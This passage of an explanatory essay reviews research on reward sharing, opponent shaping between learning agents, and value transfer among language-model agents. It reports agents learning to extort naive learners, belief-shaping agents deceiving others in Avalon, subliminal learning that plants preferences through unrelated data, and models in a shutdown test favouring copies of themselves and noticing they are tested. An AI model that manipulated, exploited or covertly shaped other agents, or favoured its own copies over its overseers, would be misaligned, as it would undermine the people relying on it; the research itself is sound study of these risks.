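In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player who cooperates ends up with 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3. A player who defects earns 5, keeps 5*s* and receives nothing, so cooperating is better if 5*s* < 3, or *s* < 0.6. If the other player defects, a player who cooperates earns nothing but receives 5(1 − *s*), while one who defects ends up with 1, so cooperating is better if *s* < 0.8. Both conditions hold when *s* is below 0.6, so cooperation is then dominant.

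This limit corresponds to the altruism weight of 2/3 that the neighbours needed, but each agent still wants only its own final reward. The exchange changes their incentives rather than their desires. The exchange also compensates an agent whose partner defects. With *s* = 0.5, a lone cooperator ends up with 2.5, whereas an altruist in the same position gets nothing.

An agent can gain by sharing its reward even when the other agent doesn't. Suppose a woman promises a man 30% of whatever she earns, and he promises nothing. She will still defect, since 70% of a larger reward is better than 70% of a smaller one. If he defects too, he gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, but if he cooperates, he gets 30% of her 5, which is 1.5. So he cooperates, and she ends up with 3.5 and he with 1.5, instead of 1 each.

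Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed reward exchange in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* and proved that enough of it will resolve any social dilemma. They define a social dilemma as a game in which each player's cooperation raises the total reward whatever the others do, each player can sometimes do better by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. If each of the *n* players keeps only 1/*n* of their own reward, the dilemma is always resolved, because all the players then share a goal. Players can usually keep more, and the largest share they can keep while still resolving the dilemma is called the game's self-interest level.

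The self-interest level tends to fall as a group grows. In one family of games that Willis and colleagues study, a player gains 1 by defecting, and by cooperating provides a benefit of 3 divided equally among the others. With *n* players, the self-interest level is 3/(*n* + 2), so two players can each keep 75% of their rewards, ten can each keep 25%, and a hundred can each keep only about 3%. But if each player's cooperation benefits just one other player, as when each farmer on a river keeps the water clean for the next farm downstream, each can keep 75% however many players there are. They pass the other 25% to the player whose cooperation benefits them.

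Simple formulas are not available for more realistic games, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes how to estimate the self-interest level by experiment. In a Markov game, the players' actions change the situation they face next. The researchers first trained agents to pursue their own rewards, then made them share more and more of those rewards, and looked for the point where the group did about as well as it ever would.

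In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly the fewer are left in a patch, and not at all once a patch is empty. When the agents shared none of their reward, they stripped the patches bare. The group collected 295 apples on average when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%, so the researchers put the self-interest level between 29% and 33%. An agent that keeps 29% passes about 12% to each of the other six, which amounts to an altruism weight of roughly 0.4 towards each.

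In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The estimated level was between 25% and 29%. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and received only its share of what the others picked, a division of labour much like Alph and Bett's. Sharing didn't help in a third game, about mushrooms. The total was highest when one player defected, so the game was not a social dilemma in the required sense.

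These estimates come from only five training runs per game, and they depend on how well the agents learn. Even at their best, the seven apple-pickers collected less than a single agent had alone. When the researchers started with agents that had never met any others, rather than ones that had already learned to be selfish, the agents learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more for themselves. The researchers imposed the sharing, so the experiments don't show that agents would agree to it.

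### What makes the commitment hold?

Suppose two players agree to share equally, and both cooperate and earn 3 each. Each now owes the other 1.5. If one keeps her 1.5 and still receives his, she ends up with 4.5. If he expects this, he has no reason to hand over his 1.5 either, and then neither has a reason to cooperate. The promise to share creates another prisoner's dilemma unless something enforces it.

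Willis and colleagues leave open what this should be but suggest several possibilities. A player may keep her word to protect her reputation, or a court may enforce a contract. A smart contract, a program that runs automatically when certain conditions are met, could make the transfer without either player's help. Each requires something that both players value equally and can hand over. Money often meets this requirement, but a good night's sleep doesn't, because the man can't give 40% of it to his neighbour.

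Misleading one's own agent raises a similar problem. Once the rival's program has cut its production to 125,000 mugs, the first firm would earn £35,156 by making 187,500 mugs, instead of £31,250 by making 250,000. But if it told its program the true cost, the rival's program would learn to make more again, so the false report works only as long as the firm leaves it in place.

A real change of desire doesn't need this kind of enforcement. A plumber who has come to hate cheating doesn't want a way out of being honest. But he can't make himself feel this way just by deciding that it would be good for business, and his customers can't inspect his desires as they could a contract.

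Computer programs may be easier to inspect. Ao and Wu describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that players can sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma by submitting programs that read each other's code before acting. A program that cooperates only with copies of itself is like a matcher whose preferences everyone can see. Later researchers have looked for versions that don't require identical programs, for example by having each program simulate the other. But inspection is useful only if the program a player shows is the one that will run.

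## What happens when learning agents shape how others learn?

Many programs go on learning as they play, so even an honest copy of one can soon be out of date. But a program that learns from its rewards changes in a fairly predictable direction, and an agent that uses opponent shaping takes advantage of this. (Researchers say "opponent" even when both agents could gain.)

### Two update rules

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other agent as fixed. Suppose agent 1's policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ₁, and agent 2's policy depends on θ₂. Let V₁ be the total reward that agent 1 can expect when the two play with these parameters, and V₂ the total that agent 2 can expect. Agent 1's naive update is

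θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁.

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old θ₁. The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how fast V₁ rises as each number in θ₁ increases, and the step size δ sets how far the agent moves along the gradient. The learner whose probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.5 to 0.35 was making a naive update.

Opponent shaping began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose method is known as LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to make a naive update of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is the other's step size and ∇₂ lists rates of change with respect to θ₂. It then tries to maximise the reward it will get *after* that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, this leads to the rule

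θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term is new. In it, ∇₂V₁ lists how much agent 1 gains or loses as each of agent 2's parameters increases. The table ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how each of agent 1's parameters affects the direction and speed of agent 2's learning. The raised T turns the list on its side so that it can be multiplied by the table. Agent 1 uses the product to change its own behaviour so that agent 2 learns something useful to agent 1.

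An agent could also only predict the other agent's next update and prepare for it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes this anticipation from shaping, in which the agent tries to change the update.

### A worked example

Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma for the neighbours, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each program's policy is only a single probability of cooperating, shaping makes things worse. The man's program learns to defect at a rate of 1 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the woman's program cooperates. Her program can slow this only by cooperating less, so the LOLA term pushes her program towards defection even faster than naive learning would.

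To do better, her program has to respond to what his does. Suppose the programs play many rounds between updates. Hers cooperates with probability *x* if his has just cooperated and *y* if his has just defected. His is a naive learner that cooperates with probability *q* whatever hers does. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.1, a naive update would lower both *x* and *y* to 0.425. A LOLA update instead raises *x* to 0.53 and lowers *y* to 0.285, because a gap between *x* and *y* gives his program something to gain by cooperating.

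If her program keeps making LOLA updates and his keeps making naive ones, the results are:

| Updates | *x* | *y* | *q* | Her reward per round | His reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.73 | 1.84 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.85 | 3.70 | 1.35 |

At first his program learns to defect. After two updates the gap is wide enough to reverse this, and his program cooperates more and more. Her program then starts to cooperate less, since it can now do so without making his learn to defect. After nine updates she earns far more than he does, but both still earn more than the 1 each that two naive learners would end up with. At the next update her program goes too far: *x* falls to 0.36, and his program starts learning to defect again. LOLA doesn't account for this reversal because it looks only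 one update ahead.

When both agents use LOLA, they can reach a more equal result. When Foerster and colleagues trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Each agent had an incentive to switch from naive learning to LOLA, and agents that tried to exploit LOLA by reasoning a level further ahead did no better.

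However, when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that this behaviour can drive the agents away from stable outcomes, and modifies LOLA's learning rule to prevent it. A LOLA agent must also know the other agent's parameters or estimate them from its behaviour.

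### Learning how to shape

Later methods let the shaping agent learn from experience how the other agent learns, so it doesn't need a formula for the other's updates. Suppose the two agents play a game of many rounds, the other agent updates its policy, they play the game again, and so on. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats this whole sequence as one larger game, in which each move is the shaping agent's choice of policy for the next repetition of the original game. The state of the larger game is the policies both agents have been using, and the reward for each move is what the shaping agent earns in that repetition. An agent trained this way can learn to accept early losses if they lead the other agent to learn behavior that benefits the shaping agent later.

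What such an agent learns depends on who it trains with. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), an agent that trains against naive learners commonly learns to exploit them, whereas two agents that train to shape each other learn to reciprocate. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the method by using a single network whose memory carries over from one game to the next. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents of this general kind learned to cooperate with each other and extort naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they had.

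### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to calculate a shaping update. An action's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the agent would otherwise expect in that situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with positive advantages more probable. Duque and colleagues replace agent 1's advantage at time *t* with

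A₁(*t*) + βγ × S(*t*) × A₂(*t*).

A₁(*t*) and A₂(*t*) are the two agents' advantages from what they do at time *t*. S(*t*) is the sum of agent 1's earlier advantages, with older ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly their weight falls, and β sets the strength of the shaping.

For example, suppose the woman could take an action with an advantage of −0.5 for her program and 1.5 for his, and βγ is 0.3. If her past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.3 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.4, so her program becomes more likely to help him. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −1.4, and her program becomes less likely to help him than if the rule had left out his advantage. An agent that uses this rule therefore tends to help partners if its past interactions with them went well, and to hurt them if those interactions went badly.

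The derivation assumes the other agent is trying to maximise its own reward and is more likely to take actions it expects to bring high reward. If agent 1 makes certain actions more rewarding for agent 2, agent 2 will take them more often. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's shaping term also multiplies the two agents' advantages together. They also prove that the term is zero at an equilibrium, so it won't move agents away from one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something like tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, each agent gains 1 for picking up any coin but loses 3 whenever the other agent picks up a coin of the first agent's colour. Their agents cooperated there with each other and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect couldn't exploit them.

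The same rule works for more than two agents if each adds up the others' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tests it in a simulation where companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. The default settings created hardly any conflict between private and collective interests, so the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective. Agents using advantage alignment then ended up with more total wealth than ordinary learners. They reduced climate risk just as much while spending less on it, because they shared the costs and spent when it mattered most.

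In this simulation, agents rewarded with the group's total, as in a full reward exchange, stopped finding the best policies once there were more than two companies and two investors, perhaps because the summed reward made it hard to isolate the effect of each agent's own actions. Duque and colleagues suggest that advantage alignment does better because it favours cooperation early in training. The agents' estimates of their future rewards lag behind their improving play, so their past advantages tend to be positive, and each agent gives the others' advantages extra weight. This bias fades as the estimates catch up. One weakness of the comparison is that all the companies in the advantage-alignment runs shared one set of parameters, as did all the investors, whereas the ordinary learners had separate ones. Duque and colleagues chose the arrangement that worked best for each method, but copies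 of one policy may coordinate more easily.

### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other. It used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, which chose their actions by producing a single letter. One copy, the naive learner, saw the rules and the last round's result, and updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each combination of actions had occurred so far, and updated only after 100 rounds, when the naive learner had already updated several times. After training, each pair played 100 games.

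In the prisoner's dilemma here, the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3 and the other gets 1, while both get 2 if they both swerve and −5 if they crash. In the stag hunt, both hunters get 4 if they both hunt stag and 1 if they both hunt hare, and if only one hunts stag, that one gets nothing and the other gets 3. The average rewards per round were:

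| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Pairs of naive learners provide a baseline without shaping for telling cooperation from exploitation. In the stag hunt, 90% of these pairs settled on hunting hare, and shaping helped both agents. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper gained almost 3 per round and the naive learner lost 0.9. The naive learner cooperated in almost every round of this game too, so its cooperation alone is not enough to show whether it is being exploited.

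In the baseline for chicken, two naive learners earned an average of 2, but in each run one learned to go straight and got 3 while the other learned to swerve and got 1. The shaper made sure that its partner was the one that swerved, which left the partner no worse off than the unlucky learner in a naive pair.

The word "extortion" covers two different results. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that make it worthwhile for the other player to cooperate but leave the extorter with most of the gains. A player who gives in to such a strategy still does better than under mutual defection, as the man did after nine updates in the worked example. The naive language model did far worse. It could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but its training had led it to keep cooperating even though it earned almost nothing.

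In Garcia Segura and colleagues' last game, the naive learner earned 2.86 instead of 1, but they had changed the shaper's payoffs in advance so that it received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. Exploiting a cooperator would have earned the shaper only 4, so it did better by cooperating. The experiment therefore shows that a shaper with a strong enough interest in mutual cooperation can teach it to a partner whose payoffs haven't changed, but not that an ordinary self-interested shaper would do so. In the original game, the shaper did the opposite. The stag hunt is better evidence that self-interested shaping can help both sides, because nobody had changed its payoffs.

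Simply making the shaper more altruistic might not have worked. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to an altruism weight of 1. The shaper would then have done best by cooperating whatever its partner did, and the partner would have done best by defecting.

To check that the shaper didn't succeed just because it had more information, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the earlier results in the same game. Both still ended up with a payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper also succeeded when its partner started out cooperating only about a quarter of the time, though it had to cooperate for longer before it could exploit that partner. But all the experiments used one small model and games with two possible actions, so the models couldn't make promises, threaten each other or explain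 themselves. Larger models that can talk might be better both at shaping others and at noticing when others try to shape them.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Shapers can exploit naive learners, yet pairs of shapers often end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains how attempts at extortion can produce this result. Its agents are sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far. Such a model can adapt to its partner during a game even though its parameters are only updated afterwards, which is called in-context learning.

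Weis and colleagues trained their agents on prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent. The other half were against a partner with a fixed strategy, made up of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents weren't told who their partners were, so they had to work out from the play how best to respond, and they learned to cooperate with each other.

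To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise a partner's strategy during the game and adopt a good response.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the old one by taking advantage of its tendency to adapt. In effect, the old agent was now a naive learner that learned within a single game.
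3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. During each game, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and later updates to their parameters made them more cooperative still.

An extorter has to reward its partner for cooperating, or the partner will have no reason to cooperate. When two extorters meet, each therefore has a reason to cooperate. Neither can keep taking most of the gains, because the other is also adjusting its behaviour to get more.

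The varied partners matter because they give the agents a reason to adapt. Agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues trained them only against other learners, and also when they were told at the start of each game who their partner was. Recognising a partner helped the matchers and the secret handshakers to cooperate because they were recognising a willingness to cooperate under the right conditions. Being told that a partner is another learner doesn't show that it will cooperate, and it removes the need to study the partner's behaviour and respond to it.

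These results come from small networks playing a single game. Half of the partners had random strategies, and a population of real agents might be much less varied. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could come to cooperate in the same way, because they already learn in context and train on very varied material, but they haven't tested this.

### Discovering a learning rule

People designed the update rules for LOLA and advantage alignment. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to produce the updates. After each match, the network takes both players' actions and its own agent's rewards, and outputs a change to that agent's policy. It has no access to the other player's rewards, parameters or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible over 100 matches. In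 training, 40% of its partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added opponents trained to exploit it.

They then tested the agent in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At first, the agent and a naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. If their choices within each round were independent, the agent would earn about 4.4 per round and the naive learner about 0.6, which is less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. But when the agent played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

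To test whether the agent had just found a strategy that makes cooperation the best response, Lee and colleagues reran the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how the agent had changed its policy along the way.

In a tournament against other learning methods, the agent earned the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. An agent earns more when both players get 3 than when it beats its partner by 2.1 to 1.3. In chicken, two of the other shaping methods had trained only against naive learners and had learned always to go straight. The new agent didn't give way to them, so their games with it mostly ended in crashes. An agent that learns to shape only partners who give in may be badly prepared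 for one who doesn't.

The method also has limits. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues had to restrict the form of the rule, and the restricted rule was almost identical to ordinary learning, with no sign of shaping.

### What is being shaped?

In all of these experiments, the naive learner's policy changes while its reward function stays the same. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) gives a general description of this process. The other agent has an internal state that determines how it acts and that changes in response to what the shaper does. The shaper's choices affect the shaper's own reward directly, and also indirectly by changing this state. In LOLA, the state consists of the other agent's parameters, while Sane and colleagues use its beliefs.

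Sane and colleagues tried their method in games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which a few players are secretly spies. Each player estimates how likely the others are to be spies and updates the estimate after seeing what they do. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a player is a spy, and the player does something that 60% of loyal players would do but only 20% of spies. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is a spy falls to 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 18%. A spy can therefore make herself look loyal by choosing such actions. Their method calculates how the agent's actions will change these estimates over several steps, and favours actions that lead others to hold beliefs under which the agent can expect a high reward.

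In Avalon, agents trained in this way won up to 56% of their games, compared with 34% for ordinary learners and 24% for agents given a fixed reward for deception. In a more complicated game, their best win rate was 21% instead of 10%, but the margins of error were too wide to tell much. All the agents had trained alongside their opponents, so they might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

The spy gets the others to trust her without changing their desire to catch spies, so this isn't preference-shaping. But the same description could cover desires if the internal state included them. In the neighbours' case, the internal state could be the man's altruism weight, which might rise each time the woman does him a favour. She could then work out which favours would make him care enough to keep quiet. None of these experiments included desires in the internal state, and to do so, researchers would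 need to know how an agent's desires respond to what others do.

It is less clear whether changing an agent's parameters changes what it wants. If desire is the same thing as reward, it doesn't, and the shaper only changed the naive learner's incentives, as if it had paid the trumpeter for each quiet night. In support of this view, a naive learner that is still learning tends to stop cooperating once cooperation no longer increases its reward, as the man's program did after her program overreached.

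But after training had stopped, the naive language model in the prisoner's dilemma went on cooperating for a reward of 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1. Training had left it with a disposition to cooperate even when that no longer served its reward. If desires are dispositions to act, this could be the beginning of a new desire, though it could also be just a habit of producing the letter C.

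These experiments support only part of Fyfe's argument. They show that an agent trained only to increase its own reward can learn to change another agent's dispositions because doing so increases that reward, even if nobody programmed it to. They also confirm that the change can help both agents or only one. But they don't show that the other agent has acquired a new end. To test this, researchers could change the game after training so that the old action no longer helps the shaper but some other action does. An agent that wanted to help would look for the new action, as the trumpeter might oil the gate. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' games, the naive learner had only two actions to choose from, so it could not show whether it would do this.

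## Do language-model agents change each other's values?

A language model that writes whole sentences can give much more evidence of what it wants than a learner that only picks one of two letters. Researchers can ask it whether equality matters, or watch which task it picks when it has to do that task afterwards. They mostly speak of a model's "values", meaning broad desires such as those for equality or tradition. But they can observe only what the model states and chooses, and a choice may come from a desire, from habit, or from a guess about what the researchers expect.

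Language models often act differently from the values they state. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites studies that found large gaps between the two, and another in which a model's values looked more or less consistent depending on how researchers asked about them. Choices are better evidence when they have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they picked, and found that all of them had similar preferences. It also helps to vary the payoffs and partners so that different preferences would lead to different actions, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does across 500 scenarios of each game.

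### One conversation or every conversation

Training sets a language model's parameters, or weights. The text the model reads during a conversation, including its instructions and other models' replies, is its context, which changes what the model does without changing its weights. For example, a travel-booking model might read another model's praise of thrift and then recommend the cheapest flight. In a new conversation without that praise, it will recommend whatever it would have recommended before. If the program running the model saves notes and adds them to later conversations, the effect can last as long as the notes do. A change in the weights affects every later conversation, even if nothing in the context refers to it.

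Training one model on another's output can change its preferences. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences comes to favour cats too, although the sequences never mention them. Cloud and colleagues first showed this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). In one comparison from *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a student with a biased teacher favoured the target animal 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a student whose teacher lacked that bias. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found it between models with different starting weights and architectures.

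Subliminal learning shows that a teacher model can pass a lasting preference to a student model. But the teacher isn't trying to do this and gains nothing from it, since the researchers choose the student's training data.

### How far a value spreads

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, studied changes that happen in context. They took 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire, and produced ten yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 on how strongly it endorsed the value.

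To perturb a value, Liu and colleagues instructed some agents to take an extreme view of it, for example to dislike equality very much. Another agent, the target, read answers from five agents, some of them perturbed, and then gave its own. The researchers repeated this with stronger and weaker perturbations and fitted a straight line to the results:

*y* = β*x* + *c*.

Here *x* is the average score of the answers the target read, *y* is the target's own score and *c* is a constant. The slope β is the target's susceptibility. If β is 0.4 and the average score of the other answers falls by 5 points, the target's score falls by 2. The averages over all 56 values were:

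| Model | Average β |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.452 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 |

Some values moved much more easily than others. For Qwen3-8B, β was about 1 for detachment from worldly concerns and for preserving one's public image, so the target's score moved about as far as the average of the answers it read. β averaged only 0.45 for values that concern the good of other people and of nature.

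Liu and colleagues tested whether the target was responding only to the other agents' confidence by having those agents write confidently without expressing the value. For ten values, this moved the target's score over an average range of 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 points when the agents expressed the value. If the effects of tone and content simply add together, about two thirds of the movement came from the content.

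However, Liu and colleagues instructed the target to examine the other agents' answers and then give "an updated answer". When they told it to give other agents' views a high weight, β generally rose further. Some of the susceptibility may therefore be obedience to these instructions. The target's model weights stayed the same throughout, and the researchers measured only the values it expressed.

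They then linked agents into networks, in which each agent read the answers of those before it, and perturbed one agent. They divided the resulting change in the final agents' scores by the change in the perturbed agent's score. This ratio averaged 0.21 in a mesh, which has many cross-links, 0.16 in a chain, 0.13 in a star and 0.11 in a tree. So if the perturbed agent's score moved by 5 points, the final scores moved by about 1 point in a mesh and half a point in a tree. The effect was larger when the perturbed agent was central or could reach more of the final agents, and smaller when it also read answers from many unperturbed agents, which diluted the perturbation.

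In a more realistic test, one agent planned an opinion piece, another drafted it from the plan and a third revised the draft. The researchers told only the planner to value detachment, and a judge scored each text from 1 to 7 for how strongly it endorsed detachment. The plans scored 7 and the final pieces 6.89. Without that instruction, the texts scored 3 at every stage. But the drafter was supposed to follow the plan, and the reviser was told not to add new claims, so both could have expressed the planner's value without adopting it, as a speechwriter can with a politician's values. Researchers would have to give the drafter a different topic and no plan to find out whether its own values had changed.

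### Drift in a simulated society

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed agents through a series of conversations. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Each persona had an age, a job, a religion and other details, along with a high, medium or low position on each of two scales. One scale ran from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first.

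The agents talked in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, and each had about six conversations. At every turn, each agent had instructions to infer its partner's values and consider whether it wanted to shift those values towards its own. Each agent kept a summary of every conversation in memory for use in later ones, but its weights didn't change.

A judge model used a five-point scale to rate the values each persona expressed. On the strict measure, a persona assigned traditional values expresses them only if the judge rates it strongly or somewhat traditional. The lenient measure also accepts "balanced". If such a persona goes from somewhat traditional to balanced, it has drifted on the strict measure but not on the lenient one. Atif and colleagues measured drift by comparing each persona's first two conversations with its whole history.

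| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start (strict) | Expressed assigned values at the start (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Few personas drifted, but the population's final mix of values differed from the one the researchers had assigned. They gave 10.3% of the personas a profile that combined traditional and survival values. By the end, the judge assigned this profile to 18.4% of personas with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share with balanced values on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6% respectively.

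Atif and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations can distort a population's values even when few individuals drift. With GPT-4o, the traditional and survival group grew by 8.1 percentage points, while only 1.9% of personas drifted. But most of the growth probably came from personas that hadn't expressed their assigned values even at the start. The distortion is therefore poor evidence that the agents changed one another, and seems to come mainly from the models' own tendencies. Drift may be somewhat more common than reported, because it is measured using a persona's whole history, including its first two conversations, which can hide a late change.

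Personal details seem to have kept some personas from expressing their assigned values. When the researchers removed these details for 82 personas, the share that expressed their assigned values at the start rose to 71% with GPT-4o, on the strict measure. Also with GPT-4o, the odds of failing to express the assigned values were about five times as high for personas instructed to be persuasive, and an agent that doesn't express its values is badly placed to spread them.

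Agents on Moltbook, a large social network for AI agents, also seem to have changed little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that what an agent wrote changed only modestly over time and that direct interaction didn't make agents more alike. Models changed more in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where they debated moral verdicts and took up values that their opponents had invoked. When two models agreed on a verdict, they shared about three of the five values they cited. But they may have adopted each other's reasons for that one verdict without caring about those values in other cases.

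### Helping for its own sake

If one agent became more helpful to another, we would still need to know why, because it might help only while their goals happened to fit together. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes terminal concern, which is valuing another agent's success for its own sake, from instrumental cooperation, which is helping because it serves one's own goals. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of terminal concern should continue even when their interests conflict, while one that helps only because they share goals should stop.

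Perrault and Wilder propose four ways to tell these motives apart:

- Tell the model that future partners will see its decisions. If it then helps more, it was probably helping partly for the sake of its reputation.
- Let it give the other agent something with little further use, such as a task that the other agent likes. This is better evidence of terminal concern than giving money.
- Describe the other agent differently without making it any more or less useful. If the model's behaviour changes, usefulness can't be the whole explanation.
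- Describe the other agent in a way that does make it more or less useful. If the model's behaviour stays the same, usefulness probably wasn't the reason for it.

They tried these methods in an imaginary world where each model must pay 10 credits a round and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. In each round, a model chooses between packages that give credits or tasks to itself and another agent. The prompt sometimes calls the other agent the model's "continuation" and sometimes its "fork". Only the word differs, because both have a copy of everything in the model's context so far.

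OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for other agents less. It usually accepted shutdown if this gave its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of terminal concern for agents it regards as close to itself, since a fork would be just as useful. The difference may also show how much the model's behaviour depends on a single word. Sol gave up more credits and more of its preferred tasks for other agents when its decisions were public, so some of its cooperation was instrumental. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture of motives.

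Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other agent's credits as highly as its own, and would let itself be shut down to keep another agent running. Making its decisions public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental. But Fable was more willing to let an agent be shut down if that agent would spend its spare credits on video games. This comparison can't show whether Fable cared less about such an agent or wanted the credits put to better use.

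The results also changed with the instructions. When the prompt said that the researchers would repeat the test many times and score the model's average credits, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, while Fable began to favour copies of itself. The models sometimes wrote that they were in a test or simulation, and GLM did so in 19% of its responses even under the ordinary instructions. Perrault and Wilder warn that the findings may not carry over to other settings.

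None of the models in this experiment was trying to change another's preferences. But researchers could use the same methods before and after two agents interact to test whether the interaction changed what either one wants. If an agent helped only in public before the interaction but also helped in private afterwards, it would be like the trumpeter who keeps quiet even when nobody could tell who was playing.

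### Influence with a purpose

Fyfe's argument concerns an agent that changes another's desires because doing so serves its own desires. No study from 2026 appears to show one language model deliberately changing another's preferences and benefiting from the change. *ValueFlow* and the work on subliminal learning support only the assumption that one agent can change what another wants. They don't show that any model had a reason to make the change, so they are weaker evidence for the argument than deliberate influence would be.

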